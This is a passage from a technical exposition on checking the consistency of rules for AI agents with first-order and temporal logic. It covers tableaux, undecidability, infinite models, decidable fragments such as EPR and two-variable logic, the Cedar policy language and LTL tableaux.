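            try b:      Supervises(b, c)    S3 gives Supervises(b, b), closed by S2
            try c:      Supervises(c, c)    closed by S2
            fresh d:    Supervises(d, c)    S3 gives Supervises(d, b) and Supervises(d, a), open
```

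Every branch that reuses an existing agent as a supervisor closes, while the branch with the fresh constant stays open. After 1,000 rounds, the open branch describes 1,001 agents. Each supervises all the earlier ones, but the newest still has no supervisor. Only the whole infinite branch fully describes a model, and that model is a copy of the natural numbers.

### Why a prover cannot report the conflict

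A real company has finitely many agents, so it cannot follow the supervision policy, just as it cannot delete a record that it must keep. The deletion conflict has a closed tableau, but the supervision policy does not, because a closed tableau proves that the formulas have no model of any size, and the natural numbers are a model of S1, S2 and S3. For the same reason, no other sound proof method can derive a contradiction from them.

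We cannot fix this by adding a formula that means "there are finitely many agents", because first-order logic has no such formula. To see why, suppose F were true in exactly the structures with a finite domain. Combine F with "there are at least two objects", "there are at least three objects" and so on for every number. If this infinite set were contradictory, it would have a closed tableau, which is finite and so would use only finitely many of the formulas. But a large enough finite structure makes all of those true, so the whole set has a model. That model must be infinite, yet F is true in it, which contradicts the assumption about F.

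An engineer can still use equality to state that there are at most 500 agents. A fair prover will eventually refute the policy together with this formula, but the refutation may be very long and does not rule out a company with 501 agents.

### Two theorems about all programs

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is satisfiable. One way to prove this result, called the Church–Turing theorem, is to imitate a computer with rules about successive events.

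An agent might have a fixed workflow of numbered steps and two queues, one for refunds to issue and one for emails to send. Each step either adds an item to a queue, or checks whether a queue is empty and removes an item if it is not. Then the agent goes to another step. If the queues can grow without limit, their lengths act as two unlimited counters, and a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation that a computer can.

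To describe a workflow in first-order logic, let 0 stand for an empty queue and s(x) for a queue with one more item than x. Let At₁(x, y) mean that some event leaves the agent at step 1 with x refunds and y emails waiting, and similarly for the other steps. Here is a small workflow:

At₁(0, 0)

∀x ∀y (At₁(x, y) → At₂(s(x), y))

∀x ∀y (At₂(x, s(y)) → At₁(x, y))

∀x (At₂(x, 0) → At₃(x, 0))

The agent starts at step 1 with both queues empty. Step 1 adds a refund. If there is an email, step 2 removes one and returns the agent to step 1. Otherwise, the agent goes to step 3, where the workflow ends. An additional formula, ∀x ∀y ¬At₃(x, y), means that the workflow never ends.

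If a workflow ends, a prover can follow it event by event until it derives that the agent reaches the last step, which contradicts the final formula. In this example, the contradiction appears after two events. If a workflow runs forever, the formulas have a model in which the objects are the natural numbers and each relation is true of exactly the queue lengths that occur at its step. The formulas are therefore satisfiable if and only if the workflow never ends. A program that could decide satisfiability could also decide whether any given computation stops, which Turing proved no program can do.

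Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that finite satisfiability is undecidable too. The proof needs formulas that describe a complete record of the run. They put the events in order, make each event follow from the one before it, and require any last event to be at the workflow's final step. A finite list of events must have a last one, so the formulas have a finite model, namely the record of the run, exactly when the workflow ends.

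Degen (2001), in *Proof Theory for Finitely Valid Sentences*, concludes that no proof system with finite proofs can generate all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. If one could, it would supply a proof whenever a workflow runs forever, so one could decide whether a workflow ends by running it while searching for such a proof. Degen instead studies infinitary proof systems, which do generate these sentences, but a computer cannot write out or check an infinite proof.

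### Three classes of rule sets

Every set of rules belongs to one of three classes:

| Class | Example | Fair prover | Fair finite model finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | D1 and D2 with a request on hold | finds a contradiction | runs forever |
| Finitely satisfiable | S1 and S2 | finds no contradiction | finds a model |
| Satisfiable only in infinite structures | S1, S2 and S3 | finds no contradiction | runs forever |

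Running a prover and a model finder side by side eventually gives an answer for any rule set in the first two classes. A third program could recognise only some of the rule sets in the last class. If it recognised all of them, one of the three programs would always stop with the right answer, and together they would decide satisfiability, which is impossible by the Church–Turing theorem.

The tableau procedure of Stoltenow and colleagues combines the prover and the model finder in a single search. One of their examples requires that at least one node exists and that every node has an arrow to another node. The procedure creates a first node, then a second, and then adds an arrow from the second back to the first. This gives the same model as the company with two agents that supervise each other.

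In the simpler of the two settings, the procedure's three outcomes ("unsatisfiable", a finite model or an endless run) correspond exactly to the three classes. In the general setting, the procedure still finds every contradiction, but it can miss a finite model by building an apparently infinite one in which some nodes could be merged.

### What a timeout means

After an hour, a search for a contradiction may be one minute from finding one or may run forever, and nobody can tell which by watching it. A timeout therefore shows neither that the rules are consistent nor that they conflict.

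No computable function of the length of the rules gives a time limit long enough for a prover to find any contradiction they contain. If one did, we could run the prover for that long and, if it found no contradiction, conclude that the rules are satisfiable. This would decide satisfiability, which is undecidable. For the same reason, no computable function of the length of the rules bounds the size of their smallest finite model.

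Cases in which neither search can succeed do occur in practice. Mathematicians in the Equational Theories Project, on whose problems Janota tested Vampire, study magmas, which are sets with one two-place operation. Some implications between equations hold in all finite magmas but fail in an infinite one. Le Floch (2025) notes in *Infinite counterexamples* that no amount of computing power lets a search for a proof or a finite counterexample settle these implications.

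SMT solvers have the same difficulty. Parsert, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Experiments on Infinite Model Finding in SMT Solving*, collected theories that have only infinite models and found that leading solvers failed even on very small, simple ones. In such a case a solver may return "unknown" before the time limit, but this gives the engineer no more information than a timeout.

A model finder that times out does at least show that there is no model up to the last size it finished.

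### Asking only about finite models

A company with finitely many agents needs rules that are finitely satisfiable. It can't follow a rule set that has only infinite models, any more than it can follow an unsatisfiable one.

Whether a rule set has a finite model is still undecidable, but restricting the question to finite models changes which answers a search can be sure to find. When infinite models are also allowed, every conflict has a finite proof, but some consistent rule sets have no model that a program can find. When only finite models count, a fair search finds a model if one exists, but by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no method can prove in every other case that there is none.

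Requiring a finite model can also be too strict. If moments in time are objects and an axiom requires every moment to have a later one, the rules have only infinite models, even when they demand nothing impossible of the agent. An engineer can leave such an axiom out, or use an SMT solver's built-in numbers for times. A later section covers agents meant to run forever, which need a different treatment.

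### Proving that there is no finite model

The program Infinox tries to prove that formulas have no finite model. It lists functions and relations that might force the domain to be infinite, then tests each one with an ordinary first-order prover (Claessen and Lillieström, *Automated Inference of Finite Unsatisfiability*, 2011).

One property it looks for is a strict order with no maximal element. A strict order is a transitive relation that never holds between an object and itself, and a maximal element is an object with nothing above it. Supervises has this property in the supervision policy. The prover has to show that Supervises is transitive, that nothing supervises itself and that everything has a supervisor, and these are S3, S2 and S1.

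This is consistent with there being no first-order refutation, because the prover derives only the three properties, which are also true in the infinite model. Infinox then relies on the counting argument about the list of supervisors to conclude that the domain is infinite. That argument had to be proved only once, outside first-order logic.

Lillieström (2019), in *Extending the Automated Reasoning Toolbox*, shows how the program helps after a timeout. In her example, the task is to determine from five axioms about sets whether two ways of combining three sets A, B and C always give the same result. The first adds to A everything in B that is not in C. The second joins A and B and then removes everything in C. The prover E had found no proof after several minutes, and the model finder Paradox had ruled out counterexamples with up to ten objects.

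Infinox reported that every counterexample must be infinite because of the function that maps each object x to the set containing only x. Different objects give different sets, and no object gives the empty set, so applying the function repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives a new set each time.

The cause was a mistake in the axioms, which treated sets and their elements as the same kind of object, so every set could be an element of another. After Lillieström separated the two kinds, Paradox found a counterexample with only two objects. If A and C both contain only a, and B is empty, the first way of combining them gives a set containing a and the second gives the empty set.

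Claessen and Lillieström tested Infinox on the relevant problems from the TPTP library and proved that over 25% of them have no finite model. Sutcliffe has used it to identify which test problems for the annual prover competition have no finite model. Success can depend on the choice of method. Lillieström reports that a mathematician tried Infinox on group theory problems he knew had no finite model, and found that it failed at first but succeeded when it searched for a strict order.

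Infinox can also fail when no single function or relation is enough to rule out every finite domain. Lillieström describes a possible case in which one function rules out domains of even size and another rules out those of odd size. Infinox tests each candidate separately, so it would miss this argument. Like the other methods, it can never be complete.

### Describing an infinite model

If the rules have only infinite models, seeing one can help an engineer find the assumption that allows the endless chain. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) suggests an indirect way to do this. A program applies the rules a limited number of times, finds a finite structure that satisfies those applications, and then raises the limit. For the supervision policy, it would produce longer and longer chains in which only the top agent has no supervisor. After seeing a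 few of these, the engineer can guess how they continue.

*An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) represents an infinite model by a finite description called a symbolic structure. Each regular node in the structure stands for one object, and each summary node stands for a set of integers, which may be infinite. Formulas of linear integer arithmetic, which allows addition and comparison but not multiplication of variables, determine which relations hold between the objects.

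The supervision policy needs a single summary node containing all the integers, with Supervises(y, x) defined as x < y. To check S1, a program replaces agents with integers and Supervises with its definition, which gives "for every integer x there is an integer y with x < y". S2 and S3 also become statements about integers. Linear integer arithmetic is decidable, so a solver can always determine whether such statements are true.

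Their program, FEST, looks for a symbolic structure by starting with a template that fixes the number of nodes and a short list of permitted formulas, such as x₁ < x₂. It writes one arithmetic formula that encodes all the structures fitting the template and gives this to an SMT solver. Any solution describes a model. If there is no solution, FEST tries a larger template.

The main example is a machine that repeats a value. In the first round it may read a value and output it. In later rounds it may output only a value it has already output, so it should never output two different values. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that should remain true after every step. The invariant is that all outputs are equal and that every value output after the first round was also output in an earlier round.

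In first-order logic, the invariant has an infinite counterexample. Suppose infinitely many rounds follow the first, and each of them has another of them before it. All of them output v₁, and each takes its value from the round before, but the chain never gets back to the first round. The machine has not yet output anything in the first round, so it can output v₀ there, which breaks the invariant. This cannot happen in a real machine, because only finitely many rounds come before any given one. Elad and colleagues add the missing axiom that every value the machine outputs has an earliest round in which it is output, and existing solvers can then prove that the invariant holds.

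They tested FEST on 21 problems about distributed protocols and linked lists, all of which have infinite counterexamples. It found a model for each one:

| Problems | Number | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that repeats a value | 1 | 0.2 seconds |
| Paxos and variants (protocols by which computers agree on a value) | 5 | 13 to 133 seconds |
| Leader election | 2 | 0.1 and 1.6 seconds |
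| Linked lists | 13 | less than 1 second |

Z3, cvc5 and Vampire solved none of the 21 problems, returning "unknown" or running out of time after ten minutes. Elad and colleagues chose the problems themselves because no standard collection existed, so the results show that FEST can solve problems the other three can't, but not how often an engineer would need it.

Not every infinite model has such a description. *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* (Elad and Shoham, 2026) extends the method from integers to other theories, including one about strings. Strings can represent an endlessly branching tree, such as one in which every agent delegates to two others. Adding a 1 to an agent's string gives the string for its first delegate, and adding a 2 gives the string for its second. The paper's program can check such a description but does not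 yet search for one automatically. Even with these extensions, some satisfiable formulas have no symbolic model. If every satisfiable formula had one, a program could decide satisfiability by listing symbolic structures until it found a model while a prover searched for a proof that none exists, but first-order satisfiability is undecidable.

Stoltenow and colleagues detect some infinite models by looking for repetition in the tableau. In one example, adapted here to agents, some agent receives work from nobody, every agent passes work to another, and no agent receives work from two others. With n agents, at least n handovers would go to at most n − 1 recipients, so some agent would receive work from two others. The rules therefore have no finite model. The tableau creates a first agent and then a second one to receive its work. If the procedure drops the first agent and renames the second,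 the remaining requirements are the same as before. Repeating this step forever gives an infinite model, so the search can stop. Agents are hard to drop under S3, because every new supervisor must also supervise all the earlier agents. Stoltenow and colleagues add that the method almost never applies to ordinary graphs, and needs a more general setting in which the procedure can drop part of a graph.

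The saturated sets from the previous section can also show that an infinite model exists without describing the model. *Constructing infinite models for non-implications* (Weber, 2024) describes some of the magma implications for which Vampire found no finite counterexample but did produce saturated sets. These sets show that the implications are false, but Weber still had to ask how to turn the output into a formal proof.

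### Changing the rules

Once an engineer knows that the rules have only infinite models, the best response is often to change the formulas. One option is to add a fact that is true of every finite system. If S2 and S3 hold in a finite company, somebody has no supervisor:

∃x ∀y ¬Supervises(y, x)

This contradicts S1, and a tableau closes after a few steps. The closed tableau proves that no finite company can follow the policy. The engineer must prove separately that the added formula is true in every finite structure that satisfies the other rules, because otherwise it could introduce a conflict of its own. Le Floch reports a similar method for magmas. A function from a finite set to itself gives different results for different objects if and only if it reaches every object. Adding this as an axiom for a few chosen functions sometimes lets a prover show that an implication holds in all finite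 magmas.

A second option is to correct the policy, for example by allowing human supervisors who need no supervisor. This changes what the company requires, so the decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the policy.

A third option is to keep the policy but express it differently. *Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) does this for protocols by replacing an existential formula with a new relation. For example, "some agent supervises x" could become Supervised(x). S1 would then be ∀x Supervised(x), which no longer makes the prover introduce a new agent. With enough such replacements, the formulas belong to a restricted language in which every satisfiable formula has a finite model and the check always ends. Padon and colleagues used this method to verify Paxos and five of its variants. The user has to choose the new relations, and the system checks that the replacements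 are sound.

The replacement loses information unless other formulas connect the new relation to the old one. If the engineer adds only "whoever has a supervisor is supervised", the weakened policy has a finite model in which a single agent counts as supervised although nobody supervises it. If the weaker formulas are inconsistent, so are the original ones, but a model of the weaker formulas may not satisfy the original policy. Adding the converse, "whoever is supervised has a supervisor", restores the meaning of S1, so the policy again requires the endless chain.

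### Whether undecidability makes the method useless

A method that may never finish can still be useful for checking rules. The Church–Turing theorem only rules out a single program that always stops with the right answer on every possible set of formulas, so it does not imply that any particular rule set is hard. A fifteen-line tableau is enough to show the deletion conflict, and a short counting argument settles the supervision policy even though neither a prover nor a finite model finder can.

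Results on real rules support this answer. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, tested rules for systems such as care robots and drones that detect tree disease. A typical rule requires a robot to start dressing a patient within ten minutes of a request unless the curtains are open. Their tool translates the rules into first-order logic with events as relational objects. The incremental method from the previous section uses the same logic, and its search is not guaranteed to end. In nine case studies, teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers used the tool to analyse 233 rules and found 62 problems, including conflicts, redundant rules and overly restrictive rules.

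The objection does apply to anyone who needs an answer by a fixed date for any rules a company may write. It is easy to write a rule with the structure of S1 by accident, such as "every agent's work must be reviewed by another agent". Such a rule does not force an infinite domain by itself, but it can when combined with an ordering. An engineer who can't accept an occasional timeout has to restrict the rule language.

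## Restricted languages in which the check always ends

If an engineer writes the rules in a language with the finite model property, in which every satisfiable formula has a finite model, every check is guaranteed to end. The rules either contain a contradiction, which a fair prover finds, or have a finite model, which a fair model finder finds. If there is also a computable limit on the size of the smallest model, the model finder is enough, because the rules must be contradictory if it finds no model within that limit.

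The supervision policy has only infinite models, so no language of this kind can express S1, S2 and S3 together. S1 falls outside effectively propositional logic, and S3 falls outside both two-variable logic and the guarded fragment.

### Existential quantifiers first

Effectively propositional logic, or EPR, has constants but no other function symbols. In each rule, all existential quantifiers must come before all universal ones. This allows "Some human supervises every agent", where the human is the same for all agents, but not "Every agent has a supervisor", where the supervisor may depend on the agent.

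Padon and colleagues state the limit on model size: a satisfiable set of EPR formulas has a model with no more objects than the formulas have constants and existential quantifiers. To see why, take any model, even an infinite one. Choose a witness for each existential quantifier, keep the witnesses and the objects that the constants name, and discard everything else. What remains of each rule is a statement about all objects, and a statement that was true of all the original objects is true of the smaller collection. No function can lead from an object we kept to one we discarded, so the smaller structure is a model. (If the formulas have no constants or existential quantifiers, we keep one arbitrary object.)

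S2, S3 and the added formula that some agent supervises some agent contain two existential quantifiers in total, so a model finder only has to try companies of one and two agents. It finds a two-agent company in which b supervises a and nobody supervises b.

The argument fails for D1, which requires a deletion for every request, because discarding objects could remove the deletion that a request needs. D2 causes no difficulty because it only forbids deletions.

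### Sorts without cycles

D1 fits an extension of EPR in which every object belongs to one sort, such as Request or Action, and every quantifier ranges over a single sort. The extension also permits some functions. A set of rules belongs to extended EPR if the graph of its sorts has no cycle. The graph has an arrow from sort A to sort B whenever a rule requires a B for every A, or a function takes an A and returns a B.

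The deletion policy has a single arrow, from Request to Action. If request a is on hold, D1 adds one deletion for a, and no rule requires anything further for a deletion. A model with one request therefore needs at most two objects, and a model with three requests needs at most six. The sorts also prevent the endless branch described in the section on fair search, where a depth-first prover kept creating deletions of deletions.

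S1 gives an arrow from Agent to Agent, which is a cycle. If every agent must instead have a human supervisor, the arrow leads from Agent to Human and there is no cycle. A company could also avoid the cycle by having a fixed number of levels, with workers under managers and managers under humans.

The test sometimes excludes harmless rules. Suppose every record has an owner, written as a function, and every customer has at least one record. The test excludes these rules because the arrows form a cycle from Record to Customer and back, although a company with one customer and one record satisfies both.

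Whether a formula fits the restricted language can also depend on whether it is used as a rule or tested as a consequence of other rules. "Some human supervises every agent" adds no arrow as a rule. But to test whether the other rules imply it, a prover adds its negation, "for every human there is an agent that this human does not supervise", which adds an arrow from Human to Agent. If the other rules already require a human supervisor for every agent, they contain an arrow from Agent to Human, and the two arrows form a cycle. This entailment check is then not certain to end, although the consistency check still is.

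Even without cycles, models can become large. If a rule requires an action for every pair of requests, ten requests can lead to 100 actions. If another rule requires a log entry for every pair of actions, the 100 actions lead to 10,000 log entries.

### Rewriting a system to fit

Padon and colleagues used this test on Paxos. In this protocol, a computer, or node, proposes a value in a numbered round, and the value is decided if a quorum of nodes, such as a majority, votes for it. They checked whether every step preserves the protocol's invariant.

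Their formulas had cycles. Part of the invariant requires that, for certain rounds and quorums, some node has moved on to a later round, which gives an arrow from Round to Node. A node may propose a value only if every member of a quorum has sent an acknowledgement, and each acknowledgement includes the round in which its sender last voted. This gives an arrow from Node back to Round.

To remove the second arrow, Padon and colleagues introduced a relation meaning "node n has joined round r", which leaves out the rest of the acknowledgement. The solver then reported a false counterexample in which a node had joined a round without sending an acknowledgement. Its earlier vote was therefore missing from the reports, and the proposer chose a different value. Adding the formula "every node that has joined has sent an acknowledgement" would have brought the cycle back. They instead changed the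 proposal step so that it used the votes directly, and proved with two further EPR checks that this did not alter the protocol's behaviour. The proof succeeded only after they also added two universal formulas to the invariant.

For each protocol, the user may have to supply the original description, the new relations, the rewritten steps, an invariant to support the rewriting and a final invariant. Padon and colleagues acknowledge that this takes expertise and creativity, but the same two relations worked for nearly every variant they tried. Stoppable Paxos, a variant that can shut itself down, was harder because its published rule for proposing commands did not fit EPR. They verified a more permissive rule instead. The equivalent for an agent would be to change the policy itself.

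The rewriting made the checks much faster. Padon and colleagues also tested the original formulas with at most two values and a limited number of rounds, leaving the number of nodes unlimited. Limiting a sort removes it from the diagram, so this too can break a cycle. They ran each check ten times with the solver Z3 and stopped it after 300 seconds:

| Check | Paxos, mean time | Stoppable Paxos, mean time |
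|---|---|---|
| Rewritten formulas, no limit on rounds | 1.0 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Original formulas, 2 rounds | 1.2 seconds | 186 seconds (5 runs timed out) |
| Original formulas, 4 rounds | 2.5 seconds | all runs timed out |
| Original formulas, 8 rounds | 86 seconds (2 runs timed out) | all runs timed out |
| Original formulas, 16 rounds | 278 seconds (9 runs timed out) | all runs timed out |

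Every check in the table belongs to a decidable language, so a complete method would eventually settle it. That guarantee is of little use to an engineer if the answer comes after the deadline. With no limit on rounds, Z3 never finished on the original formulas of any variant.

### Two variables or a guard

Two-variable logic allows any order of quantifiers, but a formula may use only the variables x and y and no functions. It may reuse them. "The supervisor of x has a human supervisor" becomes

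∃y (Supervises(y, x) ∧ ∃x (Supervises(x, y) ∧ Human(x))).

The second ∃x gives x a new meaning, so the formula can no longer refer to the original agent. S3 has to compare the first agent in a chain with the third, so it does not fit. S1, S2, D1 and D2 all fit.

Michael Mortimer proved in 1975 that two-variable logic has the finite model property. Later work showed that the smallest model is at most exponentially large in the length of the formulas. For a policy of several hundred symbols, no model finder could search every size up to that limit. *Two-Variable Logic with Two Order Relations* (2011) lists both satisfiability and finite satisfiability as NExpTime-complete, so no program can settle every case in polynomial time.

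The guarded fragment allows any number of variables but restricts how each quantifier is used. A universal statement must have the form "for all objects that stand in relation R, A holds", and an existential statement must have the form "there are objects that stand in relation R and satisfy A". The atomic formula with R, called the guard, must contain all the free variables of A. For example, let Assigned(a, t, c) mean that agent a performs task t for customer c. "Whoever is assigned a task for a customer has training for that task" is guarded, although it has three variables. "Every reviewer may read every agent's log" has only two, but it has no guard because nothing in its condition relates the reviewer to the agent.

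D1 and D2 are guarded, with For(y, x) linking the action to the request. S1 and S2 are also guarded, because a formula with a single free variable can use x = x as its guard. S3 is not, because neither of the two atomic formulas in its condition contains all three of x, y and z. The guarded fragment also has the finite model property, but deciding satisfiability can take doubly exponential time.

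| Language | Limit on the rules | Size or complexity | Deletion policy | Supervision policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | existential before universal quantifiers, no functions | at most one object per constant and existential quantifier | D2 only | S2 and S3 |
| Extended EPR | no cycle among sorts | at most one object per term | D1 and D2 | S2 and S3 |
| Two-variable logic | two variables, no functions | exponential models, NExpTime-complete | D1 and D2 | S1 and S2 |
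| Guarded fragment | a guard for every quantifier | finite models, doubly exponential time | D1 and D2 | S1 and S2 |

Because companies are finite, an engineer can still include S3. *Two-Variable Logic with Arbitrarily Many Successor Relations* (2026) cites a proof that finite satisfiability remains decidable for two-variable logic with one transitive relation. The engineer could write S1 and S2 in two variables and declare Supervises transitive instead of stating S3 as a formula. A program based on this result would always determine whether a finite company could follow the rules, and for the supervision policy it would report that none can. A check that always ends therefore does not require the finite model property. But the result covers only one transitive relation, and rules about agents often need at least two.

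### Rules about traces

Rules about behaviour usually depend on which event came first and whether two events concern the same reservation. Both relations are transitive, and two-variable logic can't define them, so logicians build them into the structures. One such structure is a data word, a finite sequence in which every position has a label from a finite list and a value from an infinite set. Formulas can test what label a position has, which of two positions comes first, whether the two are adjacent, and whether their values are equal.

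The four-event trace from the first section becomes a data word if the label records the tool and its result, and the value is the reservation number:

```
label:   LookUp   Clear   Cancel   Cancel
value:   R1       R1      R1       R2
```

*Two-Variable Logic on Data Words* (Bojańczyk, David and colleagues, 2010) proves that a program can decide whether some data word satisfies a given two-variable formula. Even with only two variables, the language can require exactly as many payments as refund requests. Four rules together do this, each using at most two variables: no two requests have the same number, no two payments have the same number, every request has a payment with its number, and every payment has a request with its number.

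To decide such formulas, Bojańczyk and colleagues translate them into a machine whose counters can grow without limit. The machine has to finish with all its counters at zero, but it can't test for zero along the way. The undecidable workflows in the previous section also had unlimited counters, and they could check at any step whether a queue was empty.

The check can still take a very long time. If formulas can't test whether two positions are adjacent, satisfiability is NExpTime-complete, as it is for ordinary two-variable logic. A rule such as "an email must directly follow each change" needs that test. Guha and Rishal (2026) note in *Set Automata and Limits of Decidability of Two-Variable Logic on Data Words* that the procedure with the test is non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time.

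The short version of Soteria's cancellation rule, given in the first section, fits the cheaper language:

∀x (Cancel(x) → ∃y (Clear(y) ∧ y < x ∧ y ∼ x)).

Here y < x means that y comes first, and y ∼ x that both have the same reservation number.

He and colleagues used a more complicated version in their experiments because the tool that checks for flown flights takes a list of flights instead of a reservation number. Before cancelling a reservation, the agent must have looked it up and checked exactly the flights that the lookup returned. The rule therefore relates three calls and compares two kinds of data, reservation numbers and flight lists. The short version would be enough if the tool accepted a reservation number.

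Bojańczyk and colleagues proved that allowing either a third variable or a second number at each position in a trace makes the language undecidable. Their proofs use Post's correspondence problem, which no program can decide. The problem is to decide whether copies of given tiles, each with one word on top and another below, can be lined up so that the top and bottom rows spell the same text. A trace can list the letters of each tile in turn and give every letter in the top row the same number as its partner in the bottom row. The formulas must ensure that both rows list the numbers in the same order. With three variables, they can state that the partners of neighbouring letters are also neighbours. With a second number for each letter, two variables are enough.

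The language also becomes undecidable if formulas can test which of two numbers is greater, because two variables are then enough to require that the numbers increase along both rows. The airline rules of He and colleagues include such a comparison, because a gift card payment must not exceed the card's balance. They also require counting, because they limit a booking to three gift cards. Bednarczyk and Witkowski prove in *A Note on C2 Interpreted over Finite Data-Words* that two-variable logic on data words is undecidable if it can both count in this way and use any number of additional two-place relations.

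Two-variable logic on data words also can't express some rules that involve only one kind of data. Suppose an agent adds refunds to a queue, removes them later, and sometimes records that the queue is empty. No "empty" event may occur between adding a refund and removing it. This rule compares three positions, and Guha and Rishal note that the logic can't express it. They add relations that test what happens between two events with the same value. The extended language remains decidable with one queue. With two queues, its formulas can describe the workflows from the previous section, and it becomes undecidable.

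*On the Satisfiability of Local First-Order Logics with Data* (2023) allows several values per object by letting a formula describe only what is within a limited distance of a given object. But its structures have no order, so a formula can't state that a check must come before a cancellation.

Extended EPR can express He and colleagues' longer cancellation rule. The calls to each tool form a separate sort, and times, reservation numbers and flight lists have their own sorts. Functions map the calls to these data, and universal formulas express the ordering of the times. The rule gives arrows from cancellations to lookups and checks, and from calls to their data, but no arrows lead back. The number of variables or kinds of data doesn't matter.

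The same is true of the other rules about earlier calls in the airline list. They lead from user lookups to reservation lookups, and from there to flight searches and checks for flown flights, without forming a cycle. The full list does not fit, because it also contains arithmetic, such as compensation of $100 per passenger. He and colleagues acknowledge that the provers they use may not finish.

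A simple audit rule can create a cycle. If the agent must write a log entry after every tool call, and writing a log entry is also a tool call, every entry requires another. No finite trace containing a tool call can satisfy this rule. The engineer can spot the problem by finding the cycle before any search begins. Exempting log entries from the rule removes the cycle and allows finite traces with tool calls to satisfy it.

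### Cedar

Amazon Web Services designed a policy language, Cedar, so that questions about policies are always decidable. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe it as a language for authorization, which means deciding who may do what to which resource. An agent's tool call has a similar form, with the agent as the "who", the tool as the action and the record as the resource. The deletion example could look like this:

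```
permit (principal, action == Action::"DeleteRecord", resource)
when { context.customerAsked };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"DeleteRecord", resource)
when { resource.disputed };
```

Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy. The two policies above therefore never contradict each other. If a customer asks the company to delete a disputed record, Cedar denies the deletion.

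But the first policy is weaker than D1 because it only permits a deletion, while D1 requires one. Cedar can't express obligations, so it has no equivalent of D1 or S1. The agent can therefore break the company's promise to delete even when Cedar enforces D2.

An engineer can still find the conflict with Cedar's analyser, which compares sets of policies. The analyser translates them into formulas for an SMT solver, which searches for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If the engineer compares the first policy alone with both policies together, the solver will find a request to delete a disputed record. The engineer then has to notice that D1 requires this deletion. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), an "unsatisfiable" result guarantees that the two sets allow the same requests.

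Cutler and colleagues show how such a comparison finds a mistake in a to-do list application. One policy let users create lists and see the lists they owned, and another forbade interns to create lists. After a developer combined them into one policy, the solver found an intern who could no longer see their own lists, because the new policy blocked both actions. In their experiments, such questions took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to translate and solve.

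The analysis is decidable because Cedar policies have no general loops and apply to one request at a time, and because the translation uses only decidable theories. Cedar has a hierarchy in which users can belong to teams and teams can belong to larger teams. Membership is transitive and nothing can contain itself, as in S3 and S2. The translation adds finitely many quantifier-free formulas for these properties instead of general axioms.

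A Cedar policy can't refer to earlier events in a trace. To enforce the cancellation rule, the application has to record whether it has confirmed that no flight has flown, and include that value in the request. The value works like the relation that Padon and colleagues introduced for nodes that have joined a round, but Cedar's analyser does not check the code that sets it. If that code marks a reservation as unflown without checking, Cedar will permit the cancellation.

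## Tableaux for runs over time

There are two common ways to represent time in a rule. One is to treat each tool call as an object and order the calls with a relation, as Soteria's cancellation rule does with Before. The other is temporal logic, which gives every formula a truth value at each moment and links the moments with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually".

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which gives engineers a rule language that looks like temporal logic but works with events. Its rules use words such as Before, After, Forall and Exists. For example, before a retail agent looks up an order, it must have found the user's ID by email, and that user must own the order. Agent-C translates such rules into first-order logic for an SMT solver, so "before" becomes a statement about the calls in a trace.

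Temporal operators have the order of time built into their meaning. They therefore need no ordering axioms, and a prover that supports them can detect some defects that no axioms about Before can expose.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describes a run as a sequence of moments numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each moment some propositions are true, such as "write" when the agent calls a writing tool. The main operators are:

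| Formula | Name | True at moment i when |
|---|---|---|
| X A | next | moment i + 1 exists and A is true at it |
| F A | eventually | A is true at i or at some later moment |
| G A | always | A is true at i and at every later moment |
| A U B | until | B is true at some moment from i onwards, and A is true at every moment from i until then |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0. LTL originally concerned only infinite runs, but researchers also use it for finite traces. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, give a delivery agent two rules:

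G(request → F deliver)

G(low → X charge)

The agent must eventually serve every request, and a low battery must lead to charging at the next moment. A finite trace that ends with a low battery breaks the second rule because it has no next moment. An engineer can allow such traces by using the weak next operator, which is always true at the last moment.

The choice between finite and infinite runs can change what a rule requires. On an infinite run, G F report means that the agent reports infinitely often. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022) explain in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* that, on a finite trace, a formula of this kind requires only a report at the last moment. Dantas and colleagues define the safety of an agent's plan over finite traces, since a plan is a finite sequence of actions. Infinite runs suit an agent that monitors a system indefinitely.

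Satisfiability is decidable and PSPACE-complete in both cases, so a program can check it using a polynomial amount of memory, though the check may take exponential time.

### A tableau that steps through time

In 2016, Mark Reynolds published a tableau for LTL that is a tree like the first-order ones. As Reynolds (2016), in *A New Rule for LTL Tableaux*, describes it, the prover splits each temporal formula into what must hold now and what the run still owes at the next moment:

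- G A becomes A now, with G A owed next.
- F A becomes A now on one branch, and F A owed next on the other.
- A U B becomes B now on one branch, and A now with A U B owed next on the other.

When only propositions, their negations and "next" formulas remain on a branch, the prover moves to the next moment. It starts that moment with only the formulas that were under "next", and splits those in turn. A branch closes if it contains a contradiction. The prover accepts an open branch when it has no "next" formulas left.

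Many branches never reach either point. For G p, every moment contains p and requires G p at the next, so the prover would repeat the same step forever. It can stop at the second moment and accept the branch, because an agent that makes p true at every moment satisfies the formula.

But repetition alone does not prove that a model exists. Reynolds gives the example G(p ∧ q) ∧ F ¬p. At each moment the prover can make p and q true and postpone ¬p, so no moment contains a contradiction. Repeating this forever does not give a model, though, because ¬p never becomes true.

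The prover therefore keeps track of promises, which are formulas of the form F B or A U B that a moment passes on to the next. A promise is fulfilled once B appears. Two rules deal with repetition:

- **Loop:** accept the branch if its current set of formulas already occurred at an earlier moment, and the branch has fulfilled every promise in that set since then.
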